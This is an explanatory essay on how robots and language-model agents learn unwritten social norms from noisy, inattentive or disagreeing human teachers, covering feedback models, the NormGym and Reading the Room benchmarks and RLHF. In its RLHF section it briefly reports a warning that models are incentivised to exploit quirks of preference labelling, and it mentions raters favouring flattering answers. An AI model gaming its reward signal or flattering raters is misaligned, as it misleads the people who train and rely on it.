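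Both robots also assume that somebody was watching. If the resident is out of the room half the time and the robot can't tell, the rates of objection fall to 20% and 2.5%, and five silences lower the odds by less than a factor of three. A robot that can see who is present should ignore silence from people who weren't there.

Cederborg and colleagues tested different readings of silence with 26 teachers, who watched videos of Pac-Man being steered through a maze and pressed a key for "correct action" or "bad action". On average, the teachers were silent 30% of the time. A learner that read silence as "good" did better than one that ignored it, even when the researchers had told the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. But the moves in the videos were better than random, so a learner could gain from treating any move it had seen there as good. Most of what a decent household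 robot does is also acceptable, so people's silence will usually follow acceptable acts. That is a reason for the robot to start by assuming violations are unlikely, but not to treat each silence as strong evidence that an act was acceptable.

Telling teachers that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful. On one maze, the learner averaged 413 when teachers were told nothing about silence and 371 when they were told it meant approval, only slightly above the 354 it averaged with no teacher. Perhaps teachers stopped confirming good moves once they thought they didn't need to.

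### Who gets corrected, and when

How often people object also depends on the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they saw fit. Half of them had a weak robot, which would have succeeded in only 25% of trials without help, and half had a competent one, which would have succeeded in 75%. They believed that they would earn more if the robot did well and that it was learning from them, though it actually followed a fixed plan.

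| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people withheld | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful movements that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Effect of silence on the odds that the robot was failing | divided by 9 | divided by 32 |
| Effect of a correction on those odds | multiplied by 44 | multiplied by 10 |

The last two rows follow from the first two by the same arithmetic as in the resident example. Silence was better evidence of success when the robot was competent, and a correction was better evidence of failure when it was weak.

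Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot too much and interfere with a weak one. They suggest that people held the competent robot to a high standard and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt. The timing fits this explanation. When the arm moved in a direct or clearly readable way, people stopped the competent robot with about 15% of its path left, and the weak one with less than 5% left. The finding also fits the changing standards that led MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues to design COACH in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

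If people become less lenient with a single robot as it improves, a new household robot will have its most lenient teachers when it makes the most mistakes. It should therefore give less weight to silences from its first weeks. People in the study also missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

The percentages will not carry over to homes. Participants left one in nine of the weak robot's failures uncorrected, even though they had nothing else to do and the rule was obvious. Needless corrections also varied widely from person to person, so a robot would have to estimate the rates for each teacher.

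### Mistakes that teachers share

Asking several people works well against random mistakes. If five teachers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Most groups probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared belief makes all the teachers wrong on the same 10% of questions, and they make independent mistakes on the rest. If each teacher is right 80% of the time overall, a majority of five is right 89% of the time. A majority of a thousand would be right at most 90% of the time, because extra votes don't help on the questions everyone gets wrong.

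Members of one family are likely to share beliefs about their furniture, so a robot would learn more from one person with a different background, such as the carpenter who laid the floor, than from a sixth family member. Chatbot users may similarly share a liking for answers that flatter them.

A teacher who knows only one good way to do something can also give biased feedback. Cederborg and colleagues compared their 26 volunteers with a program that had one winning strategy for Pac-Man and marked every departure from it as bad, even moves that would also have won. The volunteers taught better than the program, probably because they accepted several ways of winning. Most norms permit many actions, so a resident who scolds a robot for loading the dishwasher any way but their own would mislead it similarly.

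### The Boltzmann-rational model

A single error rate can't express the fact that some choices are harder than others. Most algorithms that learn from human choices instead use a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one:

*P*(option) = *e*^(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of *e*^(β × value) over all the options

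The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably people choose the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, their chance of choosing the best option approaches 100%. Suppose that leaving a wet cup on the draining board has a value of 3, leaving it on a tray 2, and leaving it on bare wood 0. With a β of 1, a person prefers the draining board to the tray 73% of the time and to the bare wood 95% of the time. People therefore make more errors when the options are closer in value.

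*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the model. One number covers the whole range from random to perfect choice, and the same formula describes people who must spend effort to find out which option is best. But the paper also argues for richer models that include people's reasons for acting and the evaluative concepts they use to decide. For instance, someone who calls an action rude gives a reason that a score for the action leaves out.

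The main objection, made in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), is that the model can't capture behaviour that is systematically worse than it could be. The formula always makes the best option the most likely choice, so a mistake that a person makes most of the time looks like a preference. If a resident always mistakenly objects to wet cups on the laminate, the robot will conclude that wet cups on laminate are bad. The paper proposes a model in which a person follows one of many possible policies, some of them flawed, so the same flaw can affect many actions. A robot can then adapt to the person's habits, in some settings within minutes. This helps it predict what the resident will object to, but it is harder for the robot to tell that an objection is mistaken.

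*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every option to make errors in the right proportions. That is an odd requirement for a model of people's limitations, although a formula can predict choices well without describing how people make them. The paper studies people who are still learning to act well. Even if such a person ends up doing nearly as well as possible, their behaviour may not reveal how they rank the worse options. A robot sometimes needs that ranking, for instance when every available action breaks some norm and it must choose the action that breaks the weakest one.

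Choices alone also can't show how strong a norm is. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a careful teacher with mild views can't be distinguished from a careless one with strong views. The robot has to infer the norm's strength from other evidence, perhaps the speaker's tone or what people give up to comply.

Two proposals keep the formula but let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes β depend on the situation, which allows for a person who is reliable about the kitchen but careless about the garage. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies to preference labels on language model outputs, and lowers β for judgements likely to be biased so that they count for less. Lowering β is sensible if one knows where the bias lies, but a biased judgement with a low weight still pushes in the wrong direction,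 and many of them can outweigh a few good ones.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch by trying to get people to judge the way the algorithm assumes they do. A company could train paid raters like this, but bystanders who correct a robot in passing won't sit through the training.

### Simulated teachers

Experiments with human teachers are slow, and researchers seldom know exactly what a person wants, so they can't count the person's errors. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote programs that compare pairs of clips of simulated robots and depart from perfect judgement in known ways:

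- One chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1.
- One reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- One is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last.
- One declines to answer when both clips are bad.
- One calls the clips equal when they are nearly as good as each other.

Two leading algorithms learned fairly well from a perfect teacher and from teachers that skipped questions or declared ties. They often learned poorly from teachers that could give wrong answers. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, skipping questions or declaring ties worked better than answering every question perfectly. So it may help to let household teachers say "I don't mind" instead of making them choose.

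The first two programs make different kinds of error. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains that the Boltzmann teacher errs mainly on close comparisons, while the teacher that reverses answers at random is equally likely to err on easy and hard ones, and gives some labels that no reward function can explain. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) designed a method that depends less on any single label. It learns what the preferred clips have in common and rewards behaviour that resembles them. Its results were more stable than those of competing methods as the number of errors varied.

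Real errors usually depend on what the teacher is looking at. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated teachers who make mistakes when two clips look alike, when a robot's movements are violent, or when the learner is unsure which clip is better. It tested RIME, a method that removes or reverses labels that disagree strongly with the learner's predictions. With 30% of labels wrong, a simulated running robot trained with RIME scored 473 when the errors were random, but 182 when they fell on the pairs of clips the learner was least sure about. A walking robot, however, did better with the second kind of error at the same rate. Methods with no filter often beat RIME, which failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons for the running robot and in 56% to 63% for two others.

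Filters that treat feedback as a mistake when it strongly contradicts the robot's predictions are risky for learning norms. If a resident objects for the first time to something the robot has done for months, such a filter would dismiss the objection, even though it may be some of the most useful feedback the robot gets.

Li and colleagues also show that a high error rate can do little harm. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, their teacher was a small model that interprets images, and it gave the wrong answer 46% of the time. The learner still did fairly well, scoring −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. The model had mostly confused images that were nearly the same, and choosing the slightly worse of two nearly upright poles does little to mislead a learner. The harm from mistaken feedback about a norm therefore depends on whether people misjudge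 serious violations or only borderline cases.

All of these simulated teachers start with the right answer and then depart from it. None is given a false belief about which wood is real or a goal that differs from the other teachers', so the benchmarks provide little evidence about either problem.

### Judging the teachers

If a robot knew how reliable each person was, it could weight their feedback accordingly. An approval from someone with a *C* of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and one from someone with a *C* of 0.7 multiplies them by 2.3. One objection from the first person would outweigh two approvals from people like the second, which together multiply the odds by less than 6.

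Griffith and colleagues left the task of estimating *C* during learning to later work. One way is to ask questions to which the robot already knows the answer, much as four-year-olds stop trusting a speaker who calls a ball a shoe. Another is to compare the teachers with one another. If two people answer yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, then:

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = (2*C*₁ − 1) × (2*C*₂ − 1)

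Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Chloe on 66%, and Ben and Chloe on 62%. The robot can use these rates to work out how often each person is right, without knowing any of the correct answers. The rates give three equations with three unknowns. If all three people do better than chance, the only solution is that Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Chloe 70%.

The calculation fails when teachers share mistakes. Suppose the three are exactly as reliable as before, but Ben and Chloe grew up with the same misconceptions and now agree on 80% of questions. The robot would estimate that Ben is right 97% of the time, Chloe 82% and Ana only 75%. It would rate Ana, the best teacher, lowest because she doesn't share the others' errors. A few questions with known answers would reveal the problem if they touched on the misconceptions.

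### Letting the teacher see what the robot believes

A robot can also reduce teacher noise by showing what it believes, so that people correct what it has got wrong. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, 87 people online taught a virtual character to sort objects into bins. Each time a teacher picked up an object, the character moved towards the bin it expected the teacher to choose. Teachers whose character started with a mistaken belief gave more examples of the rule it had wrong, which may be why they taught it better.

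The character could also show greater confidence by moving faster, but this did not significantly improve learning any further. In a second experiment, a physical robot looked at the bin it expected. Only nine of 17 students understood the look, and only those nine taught better because of it. The others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding. Hardly anyone noticed that the speed of its head movements varied.

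Teachers should be less likely to misread a robot that says how sure it is. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, propose a robot that begins its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". It would also estimate what the teacher believes about its progress, so that it could speak up when the teacher was about to repeat a lesson the robot had already learned. They plan to test the idea with a card game. In a home, the robot might say "I think wet cups can't go on wood, but I'm unsure about this shelf", and the resident would know which correction it still needed.

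Signs of learning can mislead people when a machine isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted glances and responses led people to believe it was adapting, and they changed their demonstrations to suit it. A robot that nods at every correction may therefore convince a family that it has understood, so that they stop correcting it.

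### When neither teacher is wrong

Teachers can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they follow different norms. Suppose Ana grew up in a house where nobody put cups on the dining table, and Ben in one where everybody did. Over some weeks, Ana objects to nine cups out of ten and approves one, while Ben approves nine and objects to one. Policy shaping would count ten labels each way, set *D* to 0 and put the chance that the cup is acceptable at 50%, the same as if it had no labels. But these labels are about 1,600 times as likely if Ana and Ben each follow their own norm and slip 10% of the time as they are if both answer at random.

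A robot should record who gave each correction so that it can tell random mistakes from differences in norms. People who make random mistakes contradict their own earlier corrections, while people with different norms consistently disagree with each other. A person can also be consistently wrong because of a misconception, whether or not others share it. The simplest test for this is to mention the relevant fact. If Ana stops objecting when she hears that the table is laminate, she was mistaken about the table. If she still objects, she holds a different norm from Ben.

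Once the robot has reason to think that the norms differ, it shouldn't average them or side with the majority. Regularising them, as children do with inconsistent grammar, would erase one of the two norms. Estimating each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others would rate anyone brought up differently from the rest of the household as less reliable.

An alternative is to learn a separate reward function for each group of like-minded people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* with 30 simulated users who gave different weights to qualities such as stability, steady direction and saving energy. Each user labelled only 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. The method assigns each user to the group whose reward function best predicts their labels, recalculates each group's function mainly from its members' labels,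 then repeats both steps. With three or five groups, it tended to satisfy users, including the least satisfied 30%, better than one function for everyone or one for each person. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

Grouping works because people with similar tastes can make up for one another's missing and mistaken labels, and labels from people with different tastes no longer cancel each other out. However, no real people took part, and the designers had to choose the number of groups. The method gives each user their own group's policy, which suits a walking aid worn by one person but is less suited to Ana and Ben, who share a robot and a dining table.

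The robot should store both norms, along with who holds each one and where it applies. It can then follow Ana's norm in her study and Ben's in his workshop. At the shared table, it should first look for an action that both accept, such as putting the cup on the sideboard. If there isn't one, it should tell Ana and Ben that their instructions conflict and ask them to agree on a rule. Until they answer, it should choose the action that is easier to undo. That usually means keeping the cup off the table, since a cup is quick to move and a stain may be permanent. It shouldn't settle the conflict by counting corrections, because that would favor whoever complains more often.

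## How well language-model agents learn unwritten rules from sanctions

A robot taught by untrained people has to learn from teachers who miss violations, make mistakes and disagree. Two tests from late 2026 gave language models an easier problem, in which every member of a community enforced the same norm and sanctioned every violation. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best model finished its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of attempts. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that models that picked up a norm also picked up other agents' irrelevant habits.

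### Hadfield's argument

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of both papers, thinks AI developers are pursuing the wrong goal. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she objects to extracting people's preferences or values and building them into a system, and she considers a fixed document such as a constitution insufficient. According to its ICML abstract, human societies work by having people fit their behaviour to shared classifications of what is acceptable, not by giving everyone the same preferences. These classifications come from formal and informal institutions.

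A machine that joined such a society would need normative competence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell divide this into three abilities: detecting a sanction, attributing it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjusting future actions. They also want AI systems to help enforce norms. Training alone can't supply these abilities, because norms are too numerous, change too quickly and are often arbitrary. For example, a new care-home worker has to learn how residents line up for snacks and when anyone may change the television channel, and no training data will contain that home's rules.

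One objection is that communities also enforce bad norms, including discriminatory ones, and a competent newcomer would learn these too and help sustain them by enforcing them. But knowing that a norm exists doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, and a machine has to notice a norm before it can decide to disregard it. The argument therefore works better for adding normative competence to built-in values than for replacing them, and the essay argues only against relying entirely on values from training.

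### Agents trained on punishment

Earlier simulations show what an agent can learn from sanctions when it starts with no knowledge of language or society. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents for simple video games in which players can "zap" one another. The agents share a record of every time one could have zapped another and whether it did. From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts from an image of the scene whether the group would disapprove. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. Because a zap freezes its victim for a while, agents also learn to avoid behaviour that gets them zapped.

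In one game, the agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without it, and they earned more. But some settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because an early chance pattern of planting and punishing had reinforced itself. The classifier made agents agree with their group, whether or not its norm was good.

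The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then collapsed if the training continued. One possible reason is that once agents stopped breaking a rule, the classifier got no new examples of violations and lost the ability to recognize them. A household robot that learned only from recent objections could lose a rule in the same way, because no one would object while it followed the rule.

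Agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than those with the shared record. A household robot would usually have to learn only from the sanctions it witnessed, because people don't record every sign of disapproval.

### An agent that only watches

Agents can also learn norms without sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, designed a learner that does this by watching other agents. It assumes that they share some norms while pursuing their own interests, so when one of them passes up something it wants, a norm is a likely explanation. The learner updates each candidate norm separately with Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1 to calculate how likely an action is with and without the norm. Suppose an agent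 walks past an apple on somebody else's land. Taking the apple would be worth 2 more to it than walking on, unless a norm against taking it subtracts 5 from that value. The agent would walk on 12% of the time without the norm and 95% of the time with it, so seeing it walk on raises the odds of the norm eightfold. If the agent had no use for the apple, the odds would only double. Malle, Bello and Scheutz identified the same kind of evidence in the ice-cream queue, where people wait even though they would rather not.

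The learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. After 300 steps, it had accepted, on average, 83% of the real norms from a list of 68 candidates, whereas methods that learn by trial and error can need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, so it typically held about nine false norms and four real ones. That share had fallen from 47% a quarter of the way through, when the learner had found only 25% of the real norms.

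Some of the false rules merely overlapped with true ones, while others came from coincidence. The cleaners kept the river from ever becoming more than 55% dirty, so the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was dirtier than that. The learner also underestimated a true norm, that farmers must pay their cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner ended up giving this norm a probability of only about 40%.

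Unlike a newcomer to a household, this learner had a good model of how its world worked and a list of candidate rules that included the correct ones. A language model has to think of the candidates itself.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

In NormGym, a language model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a place such as a café. The newcomer has to reach one goal, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. Six to ten agents share the space, all subject to one hidden norm from a set of 50. For example, everyone may have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or sit in an area that depends on the colour of their shirt. The researchers chose arbitrary norms, which they call "silly rules", because familiar ones would have tested what the models already knew.

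Agents are physically able to violate the norm, but a red X marks the offender for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each goal. During the learning phase, at least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can learn from others' mistakes.

The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step the model chooses a move and writes down its current guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the model in six new episodes, three in the same café and three somewhere else. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm. Standing still therefore fails, and so does taking the shortest route, which always breaks the norm.

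| | Success, same café | Success, new place | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The models could nearly always do the task, and what they had learned carried over fairly well to a new place. They mainly struggled to work out the norm. Stating the norm in one sentence helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than 200 steps of watching and making mistakes.

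The human success rate of 88% counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm got about four attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be only about 41%. The chances surely varied in practice, but the 88% figure shows only that people can solve these problems, not that they are better at them than Claude Opus 5.

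The hardest kind of norm varied by model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of episodes about queuing and 30.3% of those about sharing seats, doors and space. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on sharing (48.5%) than on queuing (20.8%). The tests used models available in September 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse, even with a million steps of practice on each norm. Two versions succeeded in 8.0% and 12.7% of episodes in the café. Both spent about 55% of their steps waiting, probably because a newcomer who stands still breaks few norms. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, both versions reached nearly all their goals but still rarely complied with the norms.

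### Learning from other agents' mistakes

Li, Zhang and colleagues had a language model score how close each written belief was to the real norm, to see which experiences the models learned from. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps and then stalled, although they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it.

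In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the theory that agents must not move within a distance of six from anyone in another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves and none drew a sanction. The model kept its theory until it received a sanction itself. Even a learner who assumed that people punish only one violation in 20 should have given up the theory, since at that rate the chance of 173 violations in a row going unpunished is about 1 in 7,000.

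The way the test presents the evidence may be part of the problem. The model's memory holds only the last ten steps, or about 30 moves, plus up to five older steps on which somebody was sanctioned. The prompt also describes the model's own sanctions in words, while sanctions on other agents appear as marks in the image. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own mistakes for that reason alone. Presenting both kinds of sanction in the same form would show how much this matters.

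Even so, a newcomer that learns mainly from its own violations is unsuitable for a home or a hospital, because somebody has to suffer each violation before the newcomer can learn from it. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also shows that a machine can learn a good deal just from watching others comply, if the candidate norms it chooses from include the right ones.

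The models also believed in rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were invented and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but also invented a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Three-year-olds invent norms too, as in the snail shell example, but adults can tell them that either way is fine. In NormGym, nobody tells the newcomer that an action is allowed, so it can correct an invented prohibition only by noticing that others do what it forbids. These models used that kind of evidence least.

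A newcomer could also succeed by copying the other agents without learning any norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that agents may behave alike because they share a norm, because it benefits them, or because they imitate one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested for imitation with eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100%. They gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, which forbade using a particular door, it interpreted the pauses as agents queuing and giving way.

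Training on similar norms helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It did best when trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm, which raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). In exercises like those it had trained on, this model judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time, up from 53.4% before training. But when it had to discover a norm, it still hardly revised its beliefs after seeing what happened to others. A larger model might gain more.

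### Shut out of the conversation

NormGym's red X shows who broke the norm and when. Real sanctions are often vaguer, as when people stop replying to someone without saying why. In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer discusses hard multiple-choice questions with two other language models that follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they answer only "No response." If it complies, they share their reasoning, which makes the newcomer's answers more accurate. Over the course of 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then gradually takes part more.

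Simply giving the newcomer a record of its last ten debates didn't work, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. In the main experiments it was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and Wynn and colleagues gave it a "normative module", in which another model edits its messages before it sends them. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the communication patterns in past debates.
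- Infer + Edit first states the norm in a sentence or two, based on messages that followed it, and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the other agents' messages with newcomer messages that met a refusal, and looks for what the refused ones lacked.
- Theory of Mind records what the newcomer thinks the norm is and what each of the other agents seems to think it is, then combines these into a revised guess.

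The modules helped a great deal, partly because three of the four are instructed to look for a hidden rule. The newcomer's own instructions mention agents who are "unwilling to engage" but not a hidden rule. The failure with memory alone may therefore show that models don't suspect a norm when others ignore them, even if they could find one by looking.

Direct Edit, the simplest module, was the most reliable and followed the norm about 61% of the time. Averaged over the modules, compliance was about 69% when Gemma 4 31B did the editing and about 35% when two weaker models did. The models succeeded 61% of the time when the norm was to add a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time when it was to use a word an exact number of times.

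Some failures probably came from the instructions rather than from the models' limited ability to infer norms. The instructions for Contrastive's editor include "no special characters", but many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. The instructions for Theory of Mind's model include ignoring message length, but some of the norms are about length.

### Copying everything

Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced, and counted how often the newcomer copied at least one of them. Modules that followed the norm better also copied the habits more often, and many combinations of module and model copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which were designed to attend to sanctions, copied habits somewhat less. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, one module's description of the norm also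 required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

The comparison between habits and the norm exaggerates the problem. If there are three habits and the newcomer independently copies each 40% of the time, it will copy at least one 78% of the time, even if it follows the norm more often than any single habit. Direct Edit is also instructed to be consistent with past messages, so it is following instructions when it copies habits. Copying a star also does no harm. A newcomer who doesn't know which of four marks opens the conversation does well to include all four, just as a child who doesn't know how a puzzle box works may sensibly copy every step.

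The researchers therefore gave the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, and limited the newcomer to 200 words. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. A sonnet alone takes about half of it, so a selective learner should have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, accuracy and compliance fell steeply with nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editor, both fell by more than half whichever module it used.

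Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately, unlike children, who copy useless steps less when copying has a downside. That is the most natural reading, but a fall in accuracy and compliance is indirect evidence of copying. A lightning bolt may also be harder to notice in a message full of verse. A comparison in which the other agents wrote sonnets but the newcomer had no word limit would help separate the two explanations.

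GPT-5.6 Sol coped much better with irrelevant habits in NormGym, perhaps because it is a far stronger model than those editing the newcomer's messages in the debates. The evidence in NormGym is also clearer, because a red X follows a single move, while a refusal follows a whole message that could be wrong in many ways. The newcomer also never sees anyone else refused, because the other two agents always comply. Their messages contain both the norm and the habits, while its own early messages contain neither, so it can't work out which difference matters by comparing accepted messages with refused ones. Once it includes everything and receives an answer, it has no reason to test which parts were needed.

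A newcomer that suspected four marks could experiment by leaving out one at a time, and after four messages it would know which omission had led to a refusal. Wynn and colleagues likewise suggest that future systems assess whether a response would have been sanctioned without a particular behaviour. Messages with one mark missing are the near misses that people seldom think of showing a robot. Here the learner can produce them itself, and only one message goes unanswered.

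## How preference labels compare with situated correction

The newcomers in those debates learned from the agents they were talking to. In ordinary training, a language model instead learns from preference labels given by raters outside the conversation. Developers train it to produce the kind of answer that raters pick, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From pairs of answers to a reward function

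Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, which merely continued a text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. There were four steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to a request, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.
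3. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicted which answer in a pair the contractor had preferred.
4. The language model practised on about 31,000 requests without human labels. Reinforcement learning pushed it towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote after the first step.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

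*P*(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* = reward of A − reward of B

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with a β of 1, so a difference of 1 again gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning.

Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is stronger when the reward model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. If the model gave A a 73% chance of being picked, the push has a strength of 0.27 when the rater picks A, and 0.73 in the opposite direction when the rater picks B.

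The fourth step includes a penalty because the reward model only estimates what raters want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, warned that this kind of training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Still, the method worked well. Contractors preferred the answers of one InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

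### Demonstration, instruction and evaluation in text

Language models also learn from demonstrations and instruction. Before any labeling, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of which was not written to teach it. Like a child listening to adults talk, it learns what people commonly say, which may not be what they ought to say. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that is asked "Can you help me understand this contract?" and continues with "Or are you too busy now?" The contractors' written answers are closer to instruction because they show the model how an assistant should reply.

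Constitutional AI adds instruction through written principles. Designers write a list of principles, and a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to them, then trains on the revisions. A model can also replace the raters in judging which of two answers follows the principles better. A principle can state where it applies, which a comparison can't, but it still needs interpreting, as "wet things never go on wood" does. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that although the designers choose the principles, the judging model interprets the words based on the text it was trained on. In one variant, a representative group of outsiders writes the principles instead.

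*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) works backwards from labels to principles by compressing a set of preference labels into a short list of written rules. These rules can reveal a bias that nobody would notice by reading thousands of labelled pairs.

A preference label is a form of evaluation, like praise or scolding, but it marks an answer only as worse than one other answer, whereas a scolding marks an act as wrong.

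### Raters and bystanders

Labels and corrections differ in more than form:

| | Preference label | Situated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Usually a paid rater, often screened and trained | Whoever is there, usually a lay teacher |
| What a mistake costs the teacher | Very little | Sometimes a stained table or a hurt child |
| When it comes | In batches, usually before release | During the action or just after it |
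| What the teacher can see | The request, the answers and perhaps earlier messages | The place, the people and often their history |
| Reasons | Some datasets record them, but the usual reward model ignores them | People give them some of the time |
| What silence means | Little, since raters are asked to judge every pair | Approval, inattention or absence |
| Whether the learner can ask back | Not during labelling | Yes, if it can speak or signal |

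The lack of stakes matters most when harm depends on what happens next. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. A resident who sees a wet cup on the table needs to speculate much less about the harm it could do.

Having people judge answers to their own questions can bring preference labels closer to the situation. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on a profile of the participant, and the other did not. With ordinary instructions to personalise where appropriate, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9% of the time. A language model given the same profile correctly predicted only 59.6% of their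 clear preferences, so knowing facts about somebody is a poor substitute for asking them. But a reward model trained on other participants' labels reached 72.8%. Much of what people want from an answer is therefore shared, and developers rely on this when they hire raters.

Batches of labels also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that the labels stay fixed after developers collect them, even while the model is in use. Developers can collect new labels and retrain the model, as Ouyang and colleagues note, and this may be enough for slow changes in manners. But it is too slow for a rule like "don't get the toys out now", which lapses ten minutes later.

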